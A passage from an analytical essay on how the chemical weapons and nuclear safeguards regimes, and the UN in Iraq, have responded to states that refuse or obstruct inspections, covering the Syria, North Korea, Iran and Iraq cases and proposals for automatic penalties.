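The penalty is not automatic, however. The Council normally needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, for a decision of substance, so 14 members can prevent it from setting a deadline by voting against or abstaining. A suspected state protected in this way cannot stop the inspectors from being sent, but it can probably bar them from the site without losing any rights.

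According to Dorn and Scott, a suspension could remove rights including voting, trading freely in chemicals with other parties, receiving information from the OPCW, rejecting individual inspectors and requesting challenge inspections. Removing the right to reject inspectors would especially suit this offence. A state cannot lose its OPCW membership, which the convention guarantees for as long as the state remains a party.

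The Conference can recommend heavier penalties, in the form of collective measures such as trade restrictions, when activities that the convention prohibits could seriously damage its purpose. This provision mentions the ban on the weapons themselves in particular, so refusing an inspection might not be enough on its own. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft treaty on AI, borrows the power to recommend collective measures. In cases of particular gravity, the Conference must also refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto sanctions.

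The test-ban treaty provides for nearly the same series of escalating responses. Its Conference can suspend a state that ignores a request to correct a problem, but can recommend collective measures only for a breach of the treaty's "basic obligations", which again seems to mean the banned act. The Conference may also refer a case to the UN, and the treaty's Executive Council can do so alone if the case is urgent.

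### Syria loses its vote

Syria is the only state to have lost rights under Article XII. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared a stockpile, which foreign ships carried away, but the OPCW came to doubt that the declaration was complete. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

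In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities for making and storing them. It also ordered twice-yearly inspections at two airbases that the investigators had linked to the attacks, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*. The vote was 29 to 3 with nine abstentions, one more than the 28 votes required.

Syria did not meet the deadline, and in April 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which suspended some of Syria's rights. According to Security Council Report's *OPCW C-25/DEC.9*, Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council, or hold office in either body. It kept most of the other rights on Dorn and Scott's list.

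HSToday (2021) describes the suspension as a response to Syria's continued use and possession of chemical weapons and its failure to meet the Council's demands. The procedure followed Article XII, with a request, a missed deadline and then a penalty. But the Council made its request because investigators had already found that Syria used the weapons, and Syria failed to comply mainly by not declaring what it still had. The case therefore does not show whether the Conference would have acted against a state that had only kept inspectors out.

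The motion passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and 57 of the 193 parties did not vote. The Conference counts only votes for and against, so the two-thirds majority was easy to reach. Under a rule like the test ban's, which requires the support of about 59 per cent of all members, the motion would have needed 114 votes and failed. Support fell short of that level even though investigators had already found that a government had used nerve agent.

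Many governments that voted against the motion to censure Syria complained that the OPCW had become politicised and questioned the investigators' legitimacy, according to Arms Control Today's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Russia argued that the investigators had exceeded their mandate. Such critics would have had less to dispute if Syria had simply refused an inspection.

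L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls Syria's loss of rights largely symbolic. The loss did not change the government's behaviour, and in the same year Syria began withholding a visa from the OPCW's lead technical expert. Syria cooperated only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, citing a "significant change in circumstances", as DW reports. Newsday (2026) describes the decision as a reward for Syria's engagement with the OPCW and its willingness to destroy stockpiles that the old government had hidden. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) states that, under the 2021 decision, the suspension was to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all the measures demanded of it. The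 Council seems to have given more weight to Syria's cooperation than to whether the destruction was complete.

### Why no one has demanded an inspection

Syria's hidden stockpiles confirm that suspicions about the country were justified. For more than a decade, any party could have demanded a challenge inspection there, but none did. Governments rarely explain publicly why they have not acted, so the evidence for every explanation of why none did is indirect.

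The threat of inspection did not persuade Syria to give up its remaining chemical weapons. Defenders of the convention can still argue that the threat is enough to deter cheating. It may have deterred some other governments, and a violation that never happened would leave no trace.

Governments may also refrain from demanding inspections because they have milder tools. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia responded with its own questions, and no state then demanded an inspection. The episode supports the idea that governments prefer to ask questions, but it offers little evidence that doing so works.

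In Syria the OPCW set up special missions instead. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), inspectors in an Article IX investigation examine whether a state has used chemical weapons, whereas the Syrian fact-finding mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. Governments later had to create a separate team to identify those responsible. Where a suspected attack took place on the victim's own territory, as in Ukraine, the victim can simply invite inspectors in.

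The risk of an embarrassing failure may be more important. The accuser has to share some of its intelligence and then wait up to five days, giving the suspect time to clear the site. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present their report as proof of innocence. The timetable makes this fear reasonable, but it does not prove that governments have held back because of it.

Governments with many secrets may also fear that demanding an inspection would bring a demand in return. The American law of 1998 suggests that the United States took this possibility seriously, and Cuba has accused it of breaking the convention at its Guantanamo Bay base. But fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because dozens of parties with few military secrets and little to fear from inspectors have not requested inspections either. They may lack the intelligence to identify a site, or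 may not want to quarrel with a stronger state.

The fact that no state has requested an inspection probably now discourages states from doing so, because each year without a request makes the first one look like a more serious accusation. Some officials and analysts have long worried that the procedure will lose its credibility if nobody uses it.

The weakness of the penalty also helps to explain the Syrian case. Refusing a challenge inspection would have put Syria in breach, but would have led only to action under Article XII and another vote on suspending its rights. Syria had already lost its voting rights by April 2021, so its government could have turned the inspectors away with little further penalty.

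## Nuclear safeguards: when being unable to verify is enough

Besides its chemical weapons, Assad's government hid an unfinished nuclear reactor. After Israel bombed it in 2007, Syria cleared the ruins and kept IAEA inspectors away from three related sites. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, even though no inspector had seen the reactor intact.

Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state if inspectors are unable to rule out that it used nuclear material for weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove that the state did so.

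### From a locked shed to the Security Council

Every NPT party without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Their safeguards agreements are modelled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, which inspectors compare with their own measurements.

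Suppose inspectors at a reactor suspect the state of hiding plutonium in a shed at the edge of the grounds. On a routine inspection they may visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance, and the shed is not one of them. The agency can seek a special inspection if its information is inadequate for its work. The two sides must then consult at once, but under the IAEA model inspectors may enter extra locations only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board and then to arbitration.

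Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that opening the shed is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to open it without delay, even during arbitration. The paragraph sets no penalty for ignoring the call. But a state that ignores it leaves the inspectors unable to account for the plutonium, and the Board can then act under paragraph 19.

Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement applies when the Board concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify" that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, defines diversion as using nuclear material, declared or not, for a prohibited purpose. The Board need not prove that diversion took place. But it must consider how much assurance earlier inspections provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot challenge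 the finding in arbitration.

The negotiators chose this wording deliberately. Carlson quotes a history of the talks by American participants, which explains that paragraph 19 lets the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". Inspectors were unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so a rule requiring proof of diversion might never have applied.

Carlson thinks the Board needs more evidence to conclude that diversion happened, enough to make diversion more likely than not. In the earlier arithmetical example, a refusal raised the probability of a violation to only 31 per cent. That would fail Carlson's test, but it would not stop the Board from acting under paragraph 19.

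Paragraph 19 is therefore close to a procedural trigger, though it covers more than refusals. The IAEA says the inability to verify may be due to "technical or other circumstances", so a fire that destroyed an honest state's records could in principle lead to a finding. The state's main protection is its right to reassure the Board, which it could do by inviting inspectors to measure the material again.

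Paragraph 19 refers the Board to Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. Under that article, the Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state doesn't correct it within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. A state that gets little help from the IAEA can tolerate these measures, and any heavier penalty has to come from the Security Council or individual governments.

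### How much the Board can choose

In practice the Board has a good deal of choice about these steps, although in theory they are automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that under the Statute inspectors "shall" report non-compliance and the Board "shall" pass the report on. But the Board must report only the non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", and paragraph 19 provides only that it "may" report. Neither text sets a deadline. The Board decides by a simple majority of those voting for or against, and no government has a veto.

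The Board has sometimes declined to make a finding. In 2004, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find non-compliance.

The Board can also make a finding and delay reporting it to the Security Council. Its June 2025 resolution on Iran used the words of paragraph 19 (Saudi Gazette) but deferred the report (UK government, 2025). The Board requested a report only in September 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

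Carlson counts six states the Board had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. He finds it surprising that the IAEA has no accepted definition of non-compliance, and warns that inconsistency could damage the credibility of safeguards. Some discretion is hard to avoid, since few governments would want the Security Council to handle every bookkeeping error. But discretion also allows a state with allies on the Board, or with a deal to offer, to delay a finding that the evidence would support.

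### What the Additional Protocol adds

After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA Board decided that inspectors should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. According to the legal commentary *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the agency's reports on Iran cite paragraph 2 of the model agreement and Board decisions going back to 1992 as the basis for this authority. In the same reports, the agency conceded that without an Additional Protocol it could not credibly assure anyone that Iran had no undeclared material.

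IAEA members agreed on the text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, though a state that cannot provide access may offer another way to answer their question. The protocol also allows managed access, which lets a state limit what inspectors see in order to protect sensitive information.

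The protocol would make it much easier to establish that the state had refused access to the shed at the edge of the reactor's grounds. The state would be in breach once the notice period ended, unless it could justify the delay. Under the basic agreement, it can argue that it is still consulting, and the inspectors have to wait for the Board to intervene.

The protocol has no penalties of its own, so a refusal still goes to the Board. States can also choose not to accept the protocol. In September 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) still urged Syria to accept it.

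### North Korea, 1992–1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors could check the date chemically. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at about 5 per cent a year, and separating the plutonium removes the accumulated americium. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The North Korean samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

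North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared, but the inspectors could not tell whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb. More waste samples would have helped, and American satellite photographs showed what looked like two undeclared waste stores at Yongbyon, the main nuclear centre.

The agency asked for access to both sites. North Korea replied that they were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the use of intelligence from a hostile country. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection. The agency has never made another such request against a state's wishes.

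On 25 February the Board used the language of paragraph 18 to declare access to the two sites essential and urgent, and gave North Korea a month to provide it. The Board avoided the word "non-compliance" because it would have had to report such a finding to the Security Council. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT.

On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and four members abstaining, to find North Korea in non-compliance and to declare, under paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board acted mainly on North Korea's written refusal to grant access. The samples were strong evidence of a false declaration, and without them the Board would have had little reason to demand access, but they did not show that any plutonium had gone into a weapon.

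The Security Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its safeguards agreement. The resolution contained no penalty. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was to take effect, but still kept the inspectors out of the two sites.

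In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors select and preserve the rods they needed. Inspectors could have used those rods to work out how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and so how much plutonium North Korea might have made earlier. In June the IAEA Board cut off all the agency's technical assistance to North Korea except medical projects, and North Korea left the agency.

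The United States considered sanctions and air strikes but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. It did not have to satisfy the inspectors about its past until a significant part of the new reactors was complete. The deal collapsed in 2002, before that stage, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors never obtained the samples they wanted from the two sites, so the original discrepancy remains unresolved.

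North Korea gained from its refusal because it could use the two sites as leverage. The other side also benefited from the deal, which stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. The Board had done what paragraph 19 allows, but the governments that had to respond cared more about future plutonium than about a few grams or kilograms already unaccounted for.

### Iran, 2003–2006

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. Iran then delayed the sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop described earlier, but by November 2003 inspectors had established that Iran had failed to report 1.8 tonnes of uranium imported in 1991, had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium and had separated a small amount of plutonium.

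The Board had enough evidence to find Iran in non-compliance that month, and the United States wanted it to. But in October Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would sign the Additional Protocol, suspend enrichment and resolve the outstanding questions (*Addressing Iran's Nuclear Programme*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2003). The Europeans did not want to endanger that promise. The Board criticised Iran's conduct but left out the word "non-compliance", as it had in its first resolution on North Korea.

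Access remained a problem. Iran had demolished the buildings and removed soil at Lavizan-Shian, a former research site in Tehran, before inspectors visited in June 2004. At the Parchin military complex, Iran let inspectors choose one of four areas in January 2005 and visit five buildings there. It called this a voluntary gesture and refused a second visit until November.

The finding came after Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. Its safeguards agreement allowed conversion under inspection, but the restart broke Iran's understanding with the three European governments. On 24 September the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures and breaches", as quoted by the Arms Control Association, constituted non-compliance. The Board had known about most of these failures for nearly two years, so the breakdown of the European deal explains the timing better than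 new evidence does.

The same resolution urged Iran to go beyond its legal duties by giving inspectors access to individuals, procurement documents and some military workshops. It left open when the Board would report Iran to the Security Council. In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals from enrichment equipment, and on 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council.

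The Board therefore reported Iran mainly for breaches that inspectors had documented. Iran's delays added to what the Board called a history of concealment, but the case did not depend on them. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work until the end of 2003, which supports the earlier suspicions.

Reporting Iran also reduced the inspectors' access, because Iran immediately stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. In July 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions because Iran had not done so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), the Council's resolutions up to 2010 also required Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation and ratify the protocol, and Iran ignored most of their demands.

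### Syria, 2008–2011 and after

The United States released its intelligence on the bombed building at Dair Alzour in April 2008, seven months after the Israeli attack. The IAEA asked to visit it and three other places that seemed connected with it. When inspectors visited the cleared site in June, they found particles of processed uranium. Syria claimed the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely.

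For years Syria would not allow a second visit. It refused access to the other three sites, saying they were military, and satellite photographs showed it landscaping them soon after the agency's request. The director general could have demanded a special inspection but did not. He may have feared that Syria would refuse without consequence, as North Korea had, though the agency never gave this as its reason.

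In May 2011 the agency reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. According to the European Union, the finding was based on the undeclared construction and Syria's failure to provide required information.

The Board thus acted on both a suspected breach and a refusal to cooperate. Satellite images, records of Syrian purchases and the uranium particles all pointed to a reactor, and because Syria refused to cooperate, it had no evidence of its own to counter this. The Board did not claim that Syria had made a weapon or even finished the reactor.

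The outcome also depended on the voting rule. The 17 supporters were fewer than half of the Board's 35 members. Under the chemical weapons Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, the finding would have needed 24 votes. The 2005 finding against Iran would also have failed under that rule, while the 1993 vote on North Korea and the 2006 vote on Iran would have passed. A low threshold lets the Board act on incomplete evidence, but a narrow majority gives the Security Council little encouragement to do more, and the Security Council took no action on Syria.

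Davenport (2026) reports in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that Assad let an IAEA team visit and take samples in 2024, and that the samples contained uranium. The agency got unrestricted access only after Assad fell that December, when Syria's new president agreed to it in June 2025. On 17 July 2026, the new government wrote to the agency that it had found a cache of nuclear material at a previously undeclared site.

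Inspectors confirmed that the cache contained around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). They also established that Syria had made the reactor's fuel domestically. Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor's design "very efficient" at making material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

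On 9 September 2026 the Board closed the case by consensus and commended Syria for "resolving its non-compliance", according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. Syria had by then supplied the missing accounts and design information. The British representative told the Board that it had been right to keep the matter on its agenda (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The non-compliance finding had not secured full access while Assad ruled, but it gave the new government a specific list of questions to answer and a way to clear the country's record.

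At the same meeting, Iran criticised how the agency had handled the case between 2008 and 2011. In *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), its delegation to the IAEA argued that conclusions should not rest solely on satellite images, information from other countries and unsupported inference. The delegation also pointed out that the Israeli attack had made inspection harder.

Iran was right about the attack, since inspectors at an intact building could have settled the question in a day. Its complaint about inference is weaker, because the agency had physical samples and Syria refused its request for more. The excavation has also shown that the agency's conclusion was correct. But one correct inference does not make the method reliable, because an honest state that had refused access for its own reasons might have found it just as hard to clear its name.

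### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

In all three cases inspectors needed more access after the finding but did not get it for years. To remedy this, Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, proposed that the Security Council adopt a general resolution before anyone knew which state would be next. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006), an IAEA finding of non-compliance would then automatically authorise three steps against the state concerned.

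The most important step was to widen the inspectors' powers. Goldschmidt (2008) drafted a "Model Temporary Complementary Protocol" for this purpose, drawing on the North Korean and Iranian cases. It would give inspectors rights beyond those in the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol until the agency could conclude that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Steps that the Board could only urge Iran to take in 2005 would become a legal duty under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace.

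The proposal would make a second refusal much easier to judge. A state could no longer argue that a military workshop lay outside its safeguards agreement, because the Council would already have ordered it to open such sites. Since the rule would apply to every state without nuclear weapons, governments could agree to it without appearing to accuse anyone.

The rule would be difficult to adopt. The five permanent members would have to give up some control over cases involving their friends. Russia and China voted against the finding on Syria in 2011 and against reporting Iran to the Council in 2026. Some versions of the plan also require the Council to adopt a second resolution naming the state. Goldschmidt describes that step as automatic, but any permanent member could veto it.

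Other governments might object that the Council was making law for them, as several did in 2004 when it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, but the safeguards treaties they agreed to limit access, and the resolution would override those limits. It would also bind only states without nuclear weapons, and it would come from a Council whose permanent members all have them.

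The rule might also make the Board more reluctant to find non-compliance. If six of the 17 governments that voted against Syria in 2011 had switched sides to avoid the automatic consequences, the motion would have failed by 11 votes to 12. Goldschmidt's plan depends on the Board making such findings, so this reluctance could protect the states the plan was meant to expose.

Finally, a government can still refuse to admit inspectors who have a right of access. North Korea ignored the Board, and Iran ignored Council orders that were already binding. In the earlier model, the proposal makes a refusal easier to prove but adds little to R, the penalty for refusing, unless governments also agree on sanctions. A state that expects an attack would have an extra reason to refuse, because the wider powers would let inspectors into more of its military sites.

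The Council has never adopted Goldschmidt's resolution. It gave inspectors comparably broad powers in Iraq in 1991, but only after a military coalition had defeated the country.

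## Iraq, 1991–2003: penalties imposed for blocking inspectors

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and work on nuclear weapons. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest. UNSCOM could inspect the sites that Iraq declared and any others it chose. Iraq accepted these powers on 6 April 1991, about five weeks after the coalition had driven its army out of Kuwait.

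The Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and it now used that embargo to enforce disarmament. Paragraph 22 of the resolution provided that the ban on Iraqi exports, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of Iraq's general conduct, including its compliance with other resolutions.

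These conditions left Iraq unsure what would end the embargo. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, pointed out that some Council members also counted a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people among the conditions. A veto normally blocks sanctions, but these had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them in force by vetoing a decision to lift them. MERIP called this a "reverse veto".

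In August 1991 the Council condemned Iraq for breaking its obligations and, in *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see. Iraq had no right to the managed access that the Chemical Weapons Convention later gave its parties. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2023), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer said these terms treated Iraq as a defeated state with no sovereign right to resist. Neither resolution set a separate penalty for keeping inspectors out, so a refusal could only prolong the embargo already in place.

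### Standoffs at the gate

On 6 September 1991 Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use helicopters, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Later that month, IAEA inspectors in Baghdad found a large collection of papers on Iraq's effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took some of the papers back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second batch, guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days, until the Security Council threatened to act. The obstruction was good evidence of guilt in this case, because the papers described a secret weapons programme.

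The next major standoff ended less clearly. On 5 July 1992 Iraq refused to let a team of inspectors into the Ministry of Agriculture, according to the Washington Institute. They watched the building from outside for more than two weeks and left after threats to their safety. At the end of July Iraq admitted a different team, drawn from countries that had not fought it in 1991, which found nothing.

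The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a collection of UN documents, contains both sides' accounts of a standoff at the Ministry of Irrigation in March 1996. An UNSCOM team arrived at about nine on a Friday evening. An Iraqi general offered to let UNSCOM's deputy chairman and some diplomats go in to check that the building was the ministry, but UNSCOM declined. At about 7.30 the next morning, ministry staff went in to work while the inspectors waited outside. The team entered at 2.30 that afternoon, more than 17 hours after it arrived. According to Iraq, the inspectors found none of the missile parts or boxes of documents they had come for.

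Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM, believed that the Council's quick and unanimous support had got the team in. Council members had summoned Iraq's ambassador within hours. But Ekéus admitted that Iraq might have removed documents during the delay.

Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, replied that the team had come on a weekend and that someone had to fetch the officials who held the keys. He added that 104 teams since 1992 had not asked to enter such a headquarters, and that the same team had visited nine other sites without trouble. His reasons might explain a delay of two or three hours, but not why staff could enter before the inspectors.

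After more refusals in June 1996, Ekéus and Aziz agreed on a procedure for sites that Iraq called sensitive. About four inspectors would enter first, and others could follow if the building seemed relevant. This gave Iraq some protection for its state secrets, but Iraq decided which sites were sensitive, and any argument at the gate about how many inspectors could enter gave the people inside more time.

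### A penalty for the officials responsible

Until 1997 the Security Council mostly responded to Iraq's refusals by condemning them. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, partly because it had barred UNSCOM's flights, but the Council did not vote for new sanctions. From 1997 to 1999 the Council tried several other responses.

| Resolution | Vote | What Iraq had done | What the Council did |
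|---|---|---|---|
| 1060, June 1996 | 15–0 | Kept inspectors out of sites | Deplored the refusal and demanded access |
| 1115, June 1997 | 15–0 | Kept inspectors out again | Suspended reviews of the embargo until October; threatened measures against officials |
| 1134, October 1997 | 10–0, five abstentions | Refused access, destroyed documents and endangered inspectors | Suspended reviews until April 1998; threatened a travel ban |
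| 1137, November 1997 | 15–0 | Barred American inspectors | Imposed the travel ban |
| 1154, March 1998 | 15–0 | Agreed to open its presidential sites | Threatened "severest consequences" for any violation |
| 1194, September 1998 | 15–0 | Suspended cooperation on disarmament | Stopped the reviews until inspectors could work fully again |
| 1205, November 1998 | 15–0 | Ended cooperation with UNSCOM | Condemned the decision and demanded its reversal |

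Suspending the reviews probably did Iraq little harm, since the United States was likely to veto any relief. In Resolution 1115, the Council made a new threat, declaring its "firm intention" to act against the officials responsible unless UNSCOM reported in October that Iraq was substantially complying with demands for access to sites and people. The threat therefore also applied if UNSCOM could not tell whether Iraq was complying.

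Carrying out the threat still required another vote. UNSCOM could not give Iraq a good report in October, but the Council only made the threat more specific. Resolution 1134 described a travel ban and gave Iraq until April 1998 to improve. China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained.

Six days later Iraq announced that no American could take part in UNSCOM's work on its territory. It may have taken the abstentions as a sign that the Council was too divided to respond, but on 12 November all 15 members voted for Resolution 1137.

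The resolution, reprinted in a meeting summary by the United Nations (1997), lists the conduct that set off the ban. Besides announcing the condition about Americans, Iraq had turned back UNSCOM officials at the border on 30 October and 2 November because of their nationality. It had kept inspectors out of sites every day from 3 to 7 November for the same reason. It had also implicitly threatened the American U-2 reconnaissance plane that UNSCOM used, tampered with monitoring cameras, and moved equipment that could serve civilian or military purposes. Iraq said it had moved the equipment to protect it from an American attack.

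Everything on the list concerned obstruction of the inspectors' work, so the threat in Resolution 1134 and the ban in Resolution 1137 formed a procedural trigger, but it needed a vote to take effect. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, called the measures the first new sanctions since the Gulf War.

The ban covered Iraqi officials and members of the armed forces who were responsible for these acts or took part in them. Other states had to keep them out, with exceptions for a state's own nationals, people on genuine diplomatic assignments, and trips approved by the Council's sanctions committee. The Council would draw up a list of names in consultation with UNSCOM.

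The ban would end one day after UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was giving inspectors unrestricted access to sites, records and people. Ending it did not require a vote, so no permanent member could use its veto to prolong the ban, as it could with the embargo. The Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said the aim was to encourage cooperation and not to punish Iraq. That aim would make the ban a measure rather than a sanction in Sur's terms.

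Sweden and France welcomed the travel ban because it would not add to the suffering of ordinary Iraqis. But it was a weak threat to the government, because palace guards had little need for foreign visas and Aziz could still fly to New York as a diplomat. IPS's *Security Council to Move on Travel Ban* (1997) predicted that people would see the ban as mild.

On the day of the vote, Iraq said it would not comply and again barred American inspectors (RFE/RL, 1997). The next day it expelled them, and Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, withdrew most of the other inspectors. About a week later Iraq let them all return. Russia had promised to work for an end to the embargo, and the United States was sending more forces to the Gulf. Either is a more plausible reason for Iraq's decision to readmit the inspectors than the travel ban.

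The ban seems to have mattered only during those few days. Iraq still kept UNSCOM out of its presidential sites, so Butler could not report the unrestricted access that would have formally ended the ban. But in September 1998 the Council left Resolution 1137 out of a list of its main earlier resolutions on access, and it responded to Iraq's later refusals in other ways.

### The presidential sites and the bombing of 1998

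By February 1998 the United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq over the presidential sites. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and signed an agreement with Aziz that opened eight of them to inspectors. UN surveyors had measured these eight at about 31.5 square kilometres, nearly a third of it artificial lakes.

At least two senior diplomats had to accompany each team and observe whether both sides kept to the agreement. Butler and the head of the IAEA still decided when to enter, and the diplomats could not stop a search. The greater weakness was that Iraq had weeks of notice. When the inspectors toured the sites in March and April, they found that Iraq had removed the documents and computers from most of them.

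During the same crisis, the Council eased the embargo because much of Iraq's population was short of food. On 20 February it more than doubled the value of the oil that Iraq could sell to pay for food, medicine and other essentials, to $5.256 billion every six months. The food shortage was a good reason to ease the embargo, but doing so also reduced the pressure on the government to admit inspectors.

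On 5 August Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament work, and on 31 October it ended all cooperation with the commission. It reversed both decisions in mid-November, hours before the United States and Britain were due to attack. A month later Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully and had, among other things, barred a team from an office of the ruling Baath Party. Butler withdrew the inspectors on American advice, and on 16 December, while the Security Council was still discussing his report, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing.

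Two governments, acting without a new Security Council vote, imposed the heaviest penalty Iraq had yet faced for obstruction. The penalty also ended the inspections, because Iraq did not let UNSCOM back in.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It offered to suspend the civilian embargo if Iraq cooperated with the new inspectors for 120 days, even if it had not yet fully disarmed. But the suspension would lapse unless the Council renewed it every 120 days, so any permanent member could restore the embargo by vetoing a renewal. Iraq rejected the offer and kept UNMOVIC out until 2002.

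### Inspectors and spies

Braut-Hegghammer said in her Oxford talk that Iraqi officials feared from the start that foreign intelligence services would use UNSCOM's equipment to listen in on them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that this had happened. According to officials and former inspectors, UNSCOM teams had carried radio scanners to learn how Iraqi security units moved files before an inspection. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this, but American intelligence had also reportedly hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, without telling UNSCOM.

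UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because it depended on governments to lend it most of its experts and to provide intelligence. The scanners had a legitimate purpose, since Iraq was coordinating its efforts to thwart inspections. But the units that hid weapons files also protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepted conversations could also help someone plan to kill or overthrow him. The bombing in December 1998 hit some of these units' barracks and headquarters as well as suspected weapons sites. Iraq and some former inspectors alleged that information from inspections had helped to choose the targets.

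Iraq would have had a strong reason to close the buildings even if it had no banned weapons. This makes its refusals weaker evidence of guilt, though it doesn't prove that the buildings held nothing banned.

The Council tried to correct the problem when it created UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the United Nations rather than for their own governments. Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA, ran UNMOVIC and insisted that governments could give inspectors intelligence but get none back. By then Iraq had little reason to believe such assurances.

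### Resolution 1441

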